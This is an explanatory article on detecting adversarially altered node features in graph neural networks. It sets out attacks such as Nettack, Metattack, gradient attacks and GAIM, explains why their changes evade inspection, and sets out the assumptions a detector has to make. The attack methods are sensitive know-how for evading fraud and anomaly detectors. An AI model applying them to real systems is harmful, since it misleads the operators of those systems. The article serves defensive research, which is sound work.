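# Detecting adversarially perturbed node features in graph neural networks

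## What is an adversarially altered node feature?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that trade, or sensors along the same pipes. Each item is a node, each connection is an edge, and the recorded properties of a node are its features. The model uses the features of a node and its neighbors to predict something about that node, such as a paper's topic or whether an account is fraudulent. An attacker can falsify a few features to try to cause a wrong prediction, and each value changed this way is an adversarially altered node feature. Few researchers have tried to find individual altered values without being told where they are. Most work on tampered graphs is about finding suspicious nodes or edges, or training models that tolerate bad input.

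### The graph as two matrices

Two matrices describe such a graph, called an attributed graph. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has $n$ rows, one per node, and $d$ columns, one per feature. Each cell $x_{ij}$, called a node-feature entry or just an entry, holds the value of feature $j$ at node $i$.

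The usual small example is Cora, a citation network of machine-learning papers. Telecom Paris, which hosts a copy, lists 2,708 papers and a dictionary of 1,433 words. An entry of $X$ is 1 if the paper uses the word and 0 if it does not. $X$ has 2,708 × 1,433 = 3,880,564 entries, of which 49,216 (1.3%) are ones, or about 18 words per paper. Sources differ on the number of links. The usual figure is 5,429 citations, while *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) has 5,278 undirected edges, or just under four neighbours per paper.

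The task on Cora is node classification, which means predicting the classes of most nodes from the known classes of a few. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers for each of seven topics, 140 in all. Their model also had all 2,708 rows of $X$ during training, including those of the unlabelled papers, so a false word that an attacker puts in an unlabelled paper is already part of the training data.

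### How one changed entry reaches other nodes

Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) is still a standard model to attack and defend. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = X.$$

Here $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and it recombines the features of each node separately. $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with an added link from every node to itself, so that a node keeps part of its own signal. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of links, the self-link included, and serves to scale the sums. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Writing $\hat A$ for the scaled adjacency matrix, the two-layer classifier is

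$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\right),$$

where row $u$ of $Z$ gives the class probabilities of node $u$.

Suppose an attacker changes $x_{ij}$ by an amount $\delta$ while the weights stay as they are. Inside the first layer, before ReLU, the vector of node $u$ shifts by

$$\hat A_{ui}\,\delta\,W^{(0)}_{j,:}\,, \qquad \hat A_{ui} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde D_{uu}\,\tilde D_{ii}}}\,,$$

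for node $i$ itself and for each of its neighbours, and by nothing anywhere else. Take a paper with three neighbours, so that $\tilde D_{ii} = 4$. The false word enters the paper's own vector with weight 1/4. If one of the neighbours has no other link, its $\tilde D_{uu}$ is 2, and the false word enters its vector with weight $1/\sqrt{8}$, about 0.35. The alteration therefore weighs more at a node the attacker never touched than at the one he did. The second layer passes the shift on by one more link, and in general a network of $k$ layers carries it $k$ links away. A shift need not flip a label. For that it has to outweigh the classification margin, which Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, define as the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any wrong one.

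Attackers can exploit this spread. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of such attacks on attributed graphs, distinguishes the target node, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, whose data the attacker can edit. If the target is not one of the attacker nodes, the paper calls this an influencer attack. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) gives an example in which small shifts in the readings of a flow sensor and a chemical analyser made a graph-based monitor raise false alarms at a tank-level sensor and miss real faults there, though the tank sensor's own readings were genuine. A defender who inspects only the misclassified node's row will find nothing wrong with it.

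### What counts as altered

Let $X^*$ be the feature matrix before the attack and $X$ the one the defender observes. An entry is altered if the attacker has made $x_{ij}$ differ from $x^*_{ij}$. With binary features, the attacker can only turn a 0 into a 1 (adding a word) or a 1 into a 0 (removing a word). With continuous features, the attacker adds a shift, $x_{ij} = x^*_{ij} + \delta_{ij}$, which can be arbitrarily small.

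Preprocessing can turn one altered entry into many. Kipf and Welling rescale each row of $X$ before training. If the rescaling makes each row sum to one, each word of an 18-word paper has the value 1/18. After the attacker adds a word, all nineteen have the value 1/19, so nineteen numbers have changed instead of one. It therefore seems wiser to look for tampering in the raw matrix.

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) searches for harmful feature changes on graphs from Amazon and Yelp. For models that average over neighbours, changing one feature dimension could produce a wrong prediction in up to 75.8% of the cases checked. In one case, changing the username length made the model classify a fraudulent Amazon account as legitimate. The 75.8% figure is a worst case, because an exact verifier finds a harmful change whenever the permitted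 range contains one, and a real attacker may not.

The attack budget limits what the attacker may change, and the form of that limit matters a good deal for detection. Zügner and colleagues add up all differences in $X$ and $A$ and cap the total at $\Delta$. For binary features, this total is the number of flipped cells, and edge changes count toward the same cap. The survey by Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, also counts changed cells, whatever the size of each change. For continuous features, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, instead limit the change in each entry to at most $\epsilon$. The attacker may then shift every entry a little, so looking for the altered entries makes sense only when the attacker changes few of them.

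Natural noise also makes recorded values wrong, but nobody chose the errors to mislead the model. A common way to simulate it, used in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026), is to add random Gaussian noise to the features of every node, in proportion to how much each feature normally varies. An attack algorithm instead changes only the entries it picks for their effect on the prediction. The term "adversarial" is not used consistently, though. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) calls a feature matrix with purely random noise "adversarial".

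Some cases fall in between. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (In, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a user, Bob, who fills in a fake profile. Bob is deceptive, but he hasn't optimised anything against a classifier. Other users connect with him because of the profile, so his false features produce misleading edges and, in time, perhaps wrong labels. A detector that treats the links $A$ as reliable evidence about the features $X$ would go wrong here, because the links partly result from the false features it is meant to detect.

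Instead of altering features, attackers can add or delete edges, which changes $A$ but not $X$. They can also inject nodes, which Chen and colleagues write as extra rows at the bottom of $X$ and extra rows and columns in $A$. An injected node has no clean version, and the attacker wrote every value in its row of $X$, so it makes sense to ask whether the whole node is genuine. The detector in *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) addresses that question and gives each node one score.

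### Poisoning and evasion

An evasion attack comes after training: the weights are final and the attacker falsifies the input to the finished model. In a poisoning attack the false values are in the data before training begins. Jin and colleagues put both into one formula. The attacker looks for a perturbed graph $\hat G$ that minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big),$$

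where $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is a loss that falls as the model's predictions on the victim nodes get worse. In evasion $G'$ is the clean graph. In poisoning $G'$ is $\hat G$ itself, so every candidate change also changes the weights, and the attacker's problem becomes much harder to solve. Poisoning can also reach further. All nodes share the same weights, so a false entry that distorts them during training can affect predictions well beyond the $k$ links of the previous calculation.

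Zügner and colleagues argue that pure evasion is not realistic for a graph like Cora. Training on such a graph also uses the features of the test nodes, so the operator has to retrain on the data the attacker altered. Evasion fits better where nodes arrive after training, the setting that Chen and colleagues adopt. Ngo and colleagues tested the same attacks with and without retraining. With one permitted change per target, seven attacks on a GCN for Cora caused errors on 13% to 32% of the target nodes in evasion and 15% to 33% after retraining, with each attack doing slightly more damage after retraining. Most of these attacks change edges, so the numbers are only a rough guide to the effect of altered features.

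The timing of an attack determines what the operator can compare suspect entries with. After an evasion attack, the operator may still have the clean training data or a model fitted to them. If the training data were poisoned, any model of normal feature values will have been fitted to the altered matrix.

### Homophily and heterophily

Without a clean copy, much of the evidence about an entry has to come from the node's neighbours, and that depends on whether neighbours are alike. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to be similar; heterophily is the tendency to be unlike. The usual measure is the edge homophily ratio, which *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) defines as the share of edges whose two ends have the same label:

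$$h = \frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal E} \mathbb 1(y_u = y_v).$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is the set of edges and $y_u$ is the label of node $u$. Graphs with a ratio of at least 0.5 typically count as homophilous. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* reports a ratio of 0.81 for Cora, so about four in five of its links join papers on the same topic. Ngo and colleagues class the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed as homophilous, and use Squirrel and Chameleon as their heterophilous graphs. High homophily helps ordinary classification, and *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates why with label propagation, a method that gives unlabelled nodes the labels of their neighbours.

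But this ratio is about labels, and an entry detector needs to know about features. Two papers on neural networks can cite each other and still share few of their 18 words. Zheng, Luan and Chen (2024), in *What Is Missing In Homophily?*, separate the two ideas and define feature homophily one feature at a time. In their model, column $j$ of $X$ arises from an unseen column $X_{:,j}(0)$, which reflects only the nodes' classes, by way of the links:

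$$X_{:,j} = \left(I - \frac{h_{F,j}}{\rho(A)}\,A\right)^{-1} X_{:,j}(0),$$

with $\rho(A)$, the largest absolute eigenvalue of $A$, as a scaling constant. A positive $h_{F,j}$ means that neighbours pull each other's values together, a negative one that they push them apart, and at zero the links have no influence on the feature. A graph can contain features of all these kinds at once. *Feature-Context Consistency* allows for this with a sign, $+1$ or $-1$, for each feature, so that disagreement with the neighbours counts as normal where it is normal. A detector that expects agreement everywhere would flag honest values of the features that repel, and would pass an attacker who copied the neighbours' values into them.

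### The detection task

The defender has $A$ and the observed $X$, with no clean copy and no list of known alterations. The task is to compute a matrix of suspicion scores

$$S = s(A, X) \in \mathbb R^{n\times d},$$

in which $s_{ij}$ is higher when tampering with $x_{ij}$ looks more likely. A natural choice is the size of the residual, $|x_{ij} - \hat x_{ij}|$, where $\hat x_{ij}$ is a prediction of the entry from other data. A threshold $\tau$ then turns the scores into a keep-mask $M$ of the same shape as $X$, with $m_{ij} = 1$ (trusted) if $s_{ij} \le \tau$ and $m_{ij} = 0$ (flagged) otherwise. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Representation Learning for Local Corruption Recovery*, set the problem up in this way for their method MAGNET, which builds an $n \times d$ mask over single attributes and then repairs what it marks. They contrast it with anomaly detectors, which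 pick out an irregular node but not the attribute at fault, and with defences that mostly rewire edges.

Scoring whole nodes is still the more common formulation. Nakarmi, Dahal and colleagues (2026), in *FoundAna*, define graph anomaly detection as learning a function that assigns one number to each node, or to each edge or each graph if those are the objects of interest. On Cora that makes 2,708 node scores or 5,278 edge scores, or a single score for the graph, against 3,880,564 scores for entries. Their own node score is

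$$s_i = \gamma_1 \lVert x_i - \hat x_i\rVert_2 + \gamma_2 \sum_{u\in\mathcal N(i)} \lvert A_{iu} - \hat A_{iu}\rvert,$$

a weighted sum of how badly a trained model reconstructs the node's features and its links; hats mark the reconstructed values, and $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$.

The first term starts from the residuals of single features and then combines them into one length, which can hide a single alteration. Suppose that every clean entry in a Cora row has a residual of 0.1 and that one altered entry has 0.9. The altered entry's residual is nine times as large as any other, but it raises the length of the whole residual vector only from about 3.79 to 3.89, a difference that ordinary variation between papers could easily hide. If the node does get flagged, the defender still has 1,433 candidate entries and must either distrust the entire row or start a second search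 inside it. Scores for individual entries are easy to turn into a score for the node, since the largest score in a row of $S$ can serve as one.

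## How do attackers choose entries, and why are the changes hard to see?

An attacker on Cora may have a budget of only half a dozen changes among nearly 3.9 million feature entries, and can't try every combination. Published attacks rank the entries by how much changing each one would move the model's output, usually using a simplified copy of the model. The ranking determines how much damage the attack does and what traces a defender could find.

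### Nettack: one best change at a time

Nettack, the algorithm that Zügner and colleagues published in 2018, works on one target node $v$. The attacker wants some wrong class $c$ to beat the target's present class $c_{\mathrm{old}}$ by as much as possible:

$$\max_{A',X'}\;\max_{c\neq c_{\mathrm{old}}}\big(\ln Z_{v,c}-\ln Z_{v,c_{\mathrm{old}}}\big),$$

where $Z$ comes from a model trained on the altered graph $(A', X')$. In the main experiments the budget $\Delta$ was the target's number of links plus two, since well-connected nodes are harder to fool.

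Retraining a model for every candidate change would take far too long, so the attacker trains a surrogate once, on the clean graph. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without ReLU. Its two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$, and the class scores before the softmax are simply $\hat A^2 X W$. Adding word $j$ to node $i$ then changes the gap between $c$ and $c_{\mathrm{old}}$ by exactly

$$[\hat A^2]_{vi}\,\big(W_{jc}-W_{jc_{\mathrm{old}}}\big),$$

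and removing the word changes it by the same amount with the opposite sign. The attacker computes this number for every entry he can edit and finds the largest gain. He does the same for edges, makes whichever single change is better, and starts again from the changed graph until the budget runs out. Before adding a word he also checks that it tends to co-occur with the words already in the row.

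The gain is a product of two numbers, one for the node's position in the graph and one for the word. For a given pair of classes, the surrogate therefore ranks the words in the same order at every node. This probably explains why, on Cora-ML (a version of Cora with 2,810 papers), the ten words that Zügner and colleagues' attack changed most often in each class account for roughly half of all feature changes. For neural-network papers, these words include "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". A defender facing hundreds of such attacks at once might notice that the same few words keep changing, but a single attack makes too few changes to reveal much of a pattern.

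### Direct and indirect attacks

In a direct attack, the attacker edits the target node itself. In an indirect attack, the influencer attack of the previous section, the attacker edits only other nodes and relies on the model to pass the effect to the target. The factor $[\hat A^2]_{vi}$ shows how this effect weakens with distance. In a part of a graph where every paper has three neighbours and there are no short loops, the factor is 1/4 for the target's own entries, 1/8 for a neighbour's and 1/16 for those of a node two links away. One false word in each of the three neighbours' rows therefore adds up to 3/8, more than the 1/4 from one false word in the target's own row. The target's features stay genuine, and each neighbour has just one wrong entry.

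Zügner and colleagues tested direct and indirect attacks on 40 target nodes in each of five random splits of the data, and retrained the GCN after every attack. On Cora-ML, the share of targets that the GCN classified correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.01 under direct attacks, and to 0.67 under indirect attacks, where the attacker could edit only five randomly chosen nodes near the target. Even randomly linking the target to papers of other classes did slightly more harm than the optimised indirect attack, lowering the share to 0.61. A direct attack still did significant damage when the attacker saw only 10% of the graph, while an indirect attacker needed to see about 75%.

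These figures overstate what altered features can do, because the attacker could also change edges. In a separate test on the surrogate, changing only features affected the loss less than changing only edges. Changing both worked best, and about three changes were then enough to cause a misclassification.

### Metattack: a gradient through training

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) presents Metattack, an attack designed to lower the accuracy of a whole model. Because Metattack is a poisoning attack, it has to account for how each change alters the model's weights.

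Training is a series of small steps,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(G)\big),$$

with learning rate $\alpha$, and each step is a formula that can be differentiated. The attacker runs the training and then applies the chain rule backwards through all the steps. The result, called a meta-gradient, tells him how the final error would change if he nudged one cell of the graph before training began. Nettack's surrogate keeps its weights fixed while the attacker searches, so it misses this effect.

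For edges, the survey by Jin and colleagues gives the score of a node pair as the meta-gradient times $(1-2A_{uv})$. The second factor is $+1$ for a missing edge and $-1$ for an existing one, so the score is high when the only available flip would do harm. The attacker makes the flip with the highest score that also passes Nettack's checks, then repeats. The same idea carries over to binary features if $x_{ij}$ takes the place of $A_{uv}$:

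$$S(i,j)=\nabla^{\mathrm{meta}}_{x_{ij}}\cdot(1-2x_{ij}),$$

with the sign of the gradient chosen so that a positive value means more errors.

Accuracy figures for Metattack are best read as figures about edge changes unless the experiment is reported to have changed features too. The Metattack paper's abstract describes attacks on "the discrete graph structure", and the budgets on Zügner and Günnemann's conference poster, from 1% to 25%, refer to changed edges. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* nevertheless describes the attack's budget as covering node attributes too. One such accuracy figure comes from Shen, Shen and Pan (2025), in *Adversarial Contrastive Graph Masked AutoEncoder Against Graph Structure and Feature Dual Attacks*. They ran Metattack on Cora at a rate of 25%, and the accuracy of a GCN trained on the attacked graph fell from 82.2% to 66.4%.

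### Gradient steps on continuous features

Continuous features let the attacker move each value gradually. A projected gradient attack alternates between a step that raises the model's error and a correction that pulls any value back into the permitted range:

$$x_{ij}\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(x_{ij}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_{ij}}\Big),\;x^*_{ij}-\epsilon,\;x^*_{ij}+\epsilon\Big).$$

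Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal L$ is the model's classification loss. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sketch such an attack with a bound on the shift, but they test only attacks that change edges.

Without a limit on the number of entries changed, the attack shifts nearly every entry it can reach. An attacker who wants to change only a few picks the entries with the largest gradient magnitudes. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022) do this in *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, where the models classify whole graphs, such as molecules. They pick the $r$ nodes that matter most to the prediction and shift the top $K$ features of each according to the sign of the gradient, with $rK\le\Delta$.

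The effect of a gradient-based attack depends heavily on the victim model. In *GAIM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran one on Cora as a baseline. They averaged the gradients of 20 stand-in GCNs, took the features with the largest values, and applied the same shift to every node under attack. When an earlier method, InfMax-Unif, chose the nodes, accuracy fell from 86.3% to only 83.5% for a GCN. For a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, it fell from 85.0% to 52.7%.

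The newest work on continuous features does not build the attack step by step. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) limits the overall size of the change, $\lVert\Delta X\rVert_F\le\gamma$, where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared shifts. On a linearised model, the best attack then has a closed formula in which the graph and the weights separate, much as they do in Nettack. The resulting $\Delta X$ has rank one, meaning that every altered row contains the same pattern of shifts, multiplied by a number that depends on the node. It was still the strongest rank-one attack in the paper's tests after the ReLU was restored.

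In a two-layer linear GCN on a connected graph, an attacker who maximises the size of $\hat A^2\,\Delta X\,W$ changes each node's features by a multiple of the same pattern. The multiple for node $i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde D_{ii}}$, which is never zero, so the attack changes every node. There is then no smaller set of attacked nodes to find, but a defender could look for the pattern repeated across all nodes.

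### GAIM: a few influential nodes

Real attackers rarely control a whole graph, and they are unlikely to control its best-connected nodes. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) builds both limits into the attack. The attacker selects fewer than $r$ nodes, each with fewer than $m$ neighbours, and adds the same small vector to each node's features. The attacker designs that vector from general knowledge of the task, without access to the model.

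GAIM, Yang and colleagues' method, chooses the nodes and features together. It is an evasion attack in which the attacker sees neither the model's weights nor its predictions. The attacker tries to change the predicted class of as many nodes as possible by editing at most $B_n$ nodes, each with at most $T$ links, and at most $B_f$ features per node. Every changed value must stay between a lower and an upper bound.

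The attacker again starts with a linear surrogate. For a candidate node $i$, a nearby node $j$ and a wrong class $c$, feature $d$ has the coefficient

$$\omega_d=\alpha_{ij}\,(w_{dc}-w_{d\hat c}),$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight with which $i$ reaches $j$, the $w$ are surrogate weights and $\hat c$ is the class that $j$ has now. If $\omega_d$ is positive, the best move is to push the feature to its upper bound, and otherwise to its lower bound. The attacker keeps the $B_f$ features that gain the most and checks whether $j$ changes class. The candidate's score is the number of nearby nodes that it can turn to the same wrong class. Flips to different classes don't count together, because features that push in different directions would weaken one another in the final attack. That final attack uses the features that came up most often across the separate calculations for $i$.

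On a version of Cora with 2,485 papers, Yang and colleagues let the attacker edit 2% of the features at 1% of the nodes, excluding the best-connected tenth of the graph. The accuracy of a GCN fell from 86.3% to 67.6%. Giving every attacked node the same feature changes made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracy at 77.7%, against 67.4% for the full method, GAIM, in that comparison. Tailoring the changes to each node therefore strengthens the attack and also removes its most obvious trace, an identical edit in many rows. On the GAT, however, GAIM was weaker than the gradient-based baseline, leaving accuracy at 61.2% compared with 52.7%.

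Yang and colleagues call their changes subtle and inconspicuous, which is fair across the whole matrix, since the budget allows 24 nodes with 28 features each, or 672 of about 3.56 million entries. The description is harder to accept within a row, because an attacker who uses the whole feature budget to add words leaves an average paper with about 46 words instead of 18. Counting the words in each row would find many of these nodes. Nettack's budget, by contrast, is small enough that its changes fall within the normal variation between papers.

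### Why the changes are hard to see

The first reason the changes are hard to see is that they make up a tiny fraction of the entries. Under Nettack's rule, the budget for a Cora paper with four neighbours is six changes. A detector that wrongly flagged only one clean entry in a thousand would raise nearly 3,900 false alarms on Cora, and even if it caught all six altered entries, they would be mixed in with the false alarms.

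A range check doesn't help with binary features either, because an altered value is still a legal 0 or 1. GAIM keeps these values legal automatically, since it moves every changed feature to one end of its range. With continuous features, a lot depends on whether the attacker's bounds are set for each feature or for the whole dataset. For Reddit, Yang and colleagues bounded every feature by the smallest and largest values in the entire dataset, so an altered entry could be far outside the normal values of its own column and still count as legal. They suspect that these wide bounds explain the large performance drop on Reddit, from 94.1% to 73.1% for a GCN. Checking each column against its own past values might have caught some of the changes.

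Unusual entries are also common in unperturbed data. The average word in Cora occurs in only about 34 of 2,708 papers, so nearly every genuine word in a row is rare on its own. The words that Nettack adds are often less surprising. In Cora-ML, for example, 28 neural-network papers already contained "bayesian" and 38 contained "probability". When Zügner and colleagues removed the attack's restrictions, it chose words such as "david", which no paper in the class had used and a reader would notice more easily. These examples don't show whether the restricted changes would also pass a learned measure of noticeability, such as HideNSeek. They also don't show whether an adaptive attacker could do better, since none of these attacks targets a particular detector.

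Finally, aggregation means that a change at one node can cause a wrong prediction at another. The operator has to trace the error back through every node within two links, and several small changes that all push the same way may each look harmless. An attacker with several nodes can also limit the side effects that might reveal the attack. *Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection* (2023) considers an attacker who owns a group of connected malicious web domains. Optimising a change for a domain and its malicious neighbours together affects an innocent neighbour less than optimising it for that domain alone.

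The choice of nodes can make the changes easier to see. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, existing attacks on the COX2 set of molecule graphs favoured well-connected nodes, which averaged up to 3.24 links, against 2.00 for nodes picked at random. Changes to well-connected nodes are presumably easier to spot, which is a practical reason for GAIM's limit on links, besides the difficulty of getting at prominent accounts.

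There is direct evidence that changes to edges leave little trace. Zügner and Günnemann found only small statistical differences between the edges that Metattack changes and ordinary ones. They could not explain why the changed edges do so much damage, and noted that an explanation might help to detect them.

### Which features can an attacker really change?

Researchers disagree about how realistic attacks on node features are. Shen and colleagues write that node features "can also be easily attacked in reality", and give the example of a fraudster who manipulates transaction histories and credit scores. Dang and colleagues argue that an attacker might simulate fake transactions in a bank's fraud-detection system, but that changing a feature such as a user's age is "less feasible".

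Neither group tested its claim. Shen and colleagues use theirs as part of the motivation for a defence, and Dang and colleagues use theirs to justify an attack that only changes edges. We can learn little about fraudsters from the feature attack that Shen and colleagues ran, because it adds random Gaussian noise to the features. At a rate of 50%, this lowered the accuracy of a GCN on Cora from 82.2% to 62.6%. But it also fills a matrix of zeros and ones with decimals, which anyone looking at the raw data would notice at once.

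The two positions are closer than they sound, since they rest on different features. How easily an attacker can change a feature depends on who writes its value. People write their own profile texts, usernames, product reviews and paper abstracts, and can put in almost anything. The username length that made a fraudulent Amazon account look legitimate in the earlier example is among the easiest features to change. Users can also change features that summarise their behaviour, such as the number or total of their payments, by acting differently, though this may take time and money. Adding to such a record is easier than erasing from it. If the bank computes features from transactions, a fake transaction changes an edge and several node features at once, so Dang and colleagues' example of a practical attack may well alter $X$ too.

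Users can't set other values directly. A bank may check a customer's age against an identity document, a credit agency calculates the credit score, and the platform records when an account was opened. A customer can influence the score by borrowing and repaying, but to change any of these values directly he would need a forged document, a corrupt employee or access to the database. An intruder who can write to the database can change age as easily as any other value. Hijacked accounts, which Zügner and colleagues also mention, are a middle case. The fraudster can edit whatever the account's owner could, on nodes that previously belonged to honest users.

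In the GAIM experiments, the node features for Reddit and Flickr are embedding vectors computed by another model. Someone who rewrites a post shifts many of the numbers in its vector at once, and has no simple way to push 5% of them to their maximum while leaving the rest unchanged. The drop on Reddit therefore seems to require an attacker with access to the stored vectors, which is much more access than a user has.

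Few attacks restrict the attacker to features that a real user could change. The attack on malicious-domain detection is an exception because it starts from a list of editable features. The attacker first calculates the ideal change to all features of a domain, then adjusts only the editable ones to come as close to it as possible. Nettack and GAIM restrict which nodes the attacker may edit, but allow changes to every feature of those nodes, including any that a real user could not change.

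## What must a detector assume when nobody knows which entries were attacked?

A defender who sees only the links $A$ and the observed features $X$ has to split each observed value into a genuine part and a perturbation. Infinitely many splits fit the same $X$, so the defender needs assumptions about genuine data and about attacks. An attacker can try to violate each of these assumptions.

### Clean signal, noise and corruption

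Zhou and colleagues, whose method MAGNET looks for single corrupted entries, write the observed features as

$$X = U + E_1 + E_2.$$

$U$ is the clean signal, $E_1$ is small noise that may affect every entry, and $E_2$ is corruption. If an attacker caused all the corruption, the nonzero cells of $E_2$ are the altered entries, and $U + E_1$ is the matrix $X^*$ from before the attack. Zhou and colleagues assume that the noise averages zero, that $E_2$ is sparse (mostly zeros), and that $X$ is close to $U$ wherever there is no corruption. Their detector therefore relies on corruption being rare and standing out from a smooth signal, although they describe it as free of assumptions about the distribution of the corruption.

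*Signal Recovery on Graphs* (Chen, Sandryhaila and colleagues, 2014) had already used almost the same sum for data such as temperatures, with two added conditions on the clean part, $U$. Neighbouring nodes should have similar values, so that $\lVert U - AU\rVert_F^2$ is small when $A$ is scaled to have a largest eigenvalue of 1. The matrix $U$ should also have low rank, meaning that all its columns are mixtures of a few patterns.

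The sum fits temperatures better than word features. The average Cora word occurs in 1.3% of papers, so a smooth prediction for any one entry will usually be close to 0. A word that really occurs in a paper then leaves a residual close to 1, as large as that of a word the attacker added, which contradicts the assumption that the noise is small.

### Why the data alone cannot settle it

Setting $U = X$ and both error terms to zero always satisfies the equation. Preferring the fewest corrupted entries doesn't help by itself, because it always selects this solution, in which no entry is corrupted.

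An attacker might add a nineteenth word to a paper that has 18 words and no links. An honest author could have written the same 19 words, and $X$ and $A$ would then be identical. A detector that uses only $X$ and $A$ gives the same scores in both cases, so it either misses the attack or flags the honest paper. Even a defender who knew that exactly one entry in the row was false would have 1,433 candidates, since any of the 19 words might have been added and any of the 1,414 absent words might have been deleted. In a GCN, an isolated paper is also easy to harm, because no neighbours' features dilute the false word.

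The same problem arises in robust principal component analysis, which separates a matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part. *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (2009) gives the example of a matrix with a 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere. This matrix is both low-rank and sparse, so it could be all signal or all corruption. To get a unique answer, we have to rule out such overlaps, a condition that *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) calls transversality.

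*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about images. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in some training images so that it later triggers a prediction of the attacker's choice. The researchers pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, and adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained classifier towards "cat". Adding a tennis ball pushed predictions towards "tennis ball" without any tampering with the training data. The researchers conclude that every defence needs some assumption to separate planted patterns from natural ones.

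### The attacker alters few entries

Sparsity becomes useful once the defender also restricts which columns count as clean. Suppose two explanations fit the observed column of one feature, $u + e = u' + e'$, where $u$ and $u'$ are clean columns and $e$ and $e'$ each alter at most $k$ entries. Then $u - u' = e' - e$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If any two different clean columns differ in at least $2k+1$ entries, $u$ and $u'$ must be the same, so only one explanation is possible. This argument is the core of a recovery theorem by Chen, Sandryhaila and colleagues.

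The condition holds in one ideal case. If the graph is connected and clean columns satisfy $u = Au$ exactly, every clean column is a multiple of a single pattern that has no zeros, so the defender can recover the column as long as the attacker altered fewer than half the nodes. Real features are rougher. The theorem nominally allows some roughness, but its condition then fails even for one altered entry, because a small enough spike at a single node also counts as smooth. Sparsity and smoothness can therefore identify an alteration only if it is large compared with the normal differences between neighbours.

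The location of the altered entries also matters. The guarantee in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* assumes that corrupted positions are distributed uniformly at random, but no sensible attacker would choose them that way. *Robust Subspace Learning* (2017) points out that corruption confined to the same few positions is low-rank, and has rank one if the values are also the same. The attack described earlier, which adds one fixed vector to every chosen node, has this rank-one form, so a low-rank model could absorb it into $U$.

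### Genuine features are predictable

A residual can help detect tampering only if genuine feature values are related to the node's links or its other features. The isolated paper has no links, so the only evidence is how well the 19th word fits with the other 18. Nettack's co-occurrence check weakens that evidence by restricting the attacker to words that fit.

This assumption also makes a detector more likely to flag unusual nodes that nobody attacked. Khaddaj and colleagues note that some image defences work only if widely shared features are enough for good predictions, while many useful features occur in just a few examples. The same problem arises when a paper introduces a new term or borrows one from another field, because its most informative word may also be the one most likely to be flagged.

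### Links and labels are genuine

When two linked papers have different values for a feature, either a value or the link may be false. In and colleagues describe what earlier defences assume. AirGNN looks for noisy features at nodes that differ from their neighbours, which works only if the links are correct. RSGNN and STABLE treat similar features as evidence for a link, so they need correct features. SG-GSR allows for errors in both features and links but needs correct labels. MAGNET uses the links as they are. If an attacker adds a word to a paper and also links that paper to others that use the word, the false word and false links will be consistent with each other.

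Labels can help because they indicate which words to expect, for example "bayesian" in a paper on neural networks. But in the usual Cora setup, only 140 papers have known labels. For the rest, the defender would have to use predicted labels, which the attack is meant to change. If a predicted label is wrong, an entire row of unaltered words could look out of place.

### The attacker does not know the detector

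An adaptive attacker can restrict its search to changes that stay within the detector's threshold, $s_{ij} \le \tau$. Khaddaj and colleagues cite such an attack on image defences that look for outliers in a model's internal representation, where the poisoned images don't stand out.

Even a strict threshold on each feature may let a large total change through. Suppose a node has 1,433 continuous features between 0 and 1, and the detector allows each to shift by 0.02. An attacker can shift all of them, for a total change of 28.7, about as much as the 28 full flips per node in the GAIM experiment on Cora. Shifting every feature also violates the sparsity assumption.

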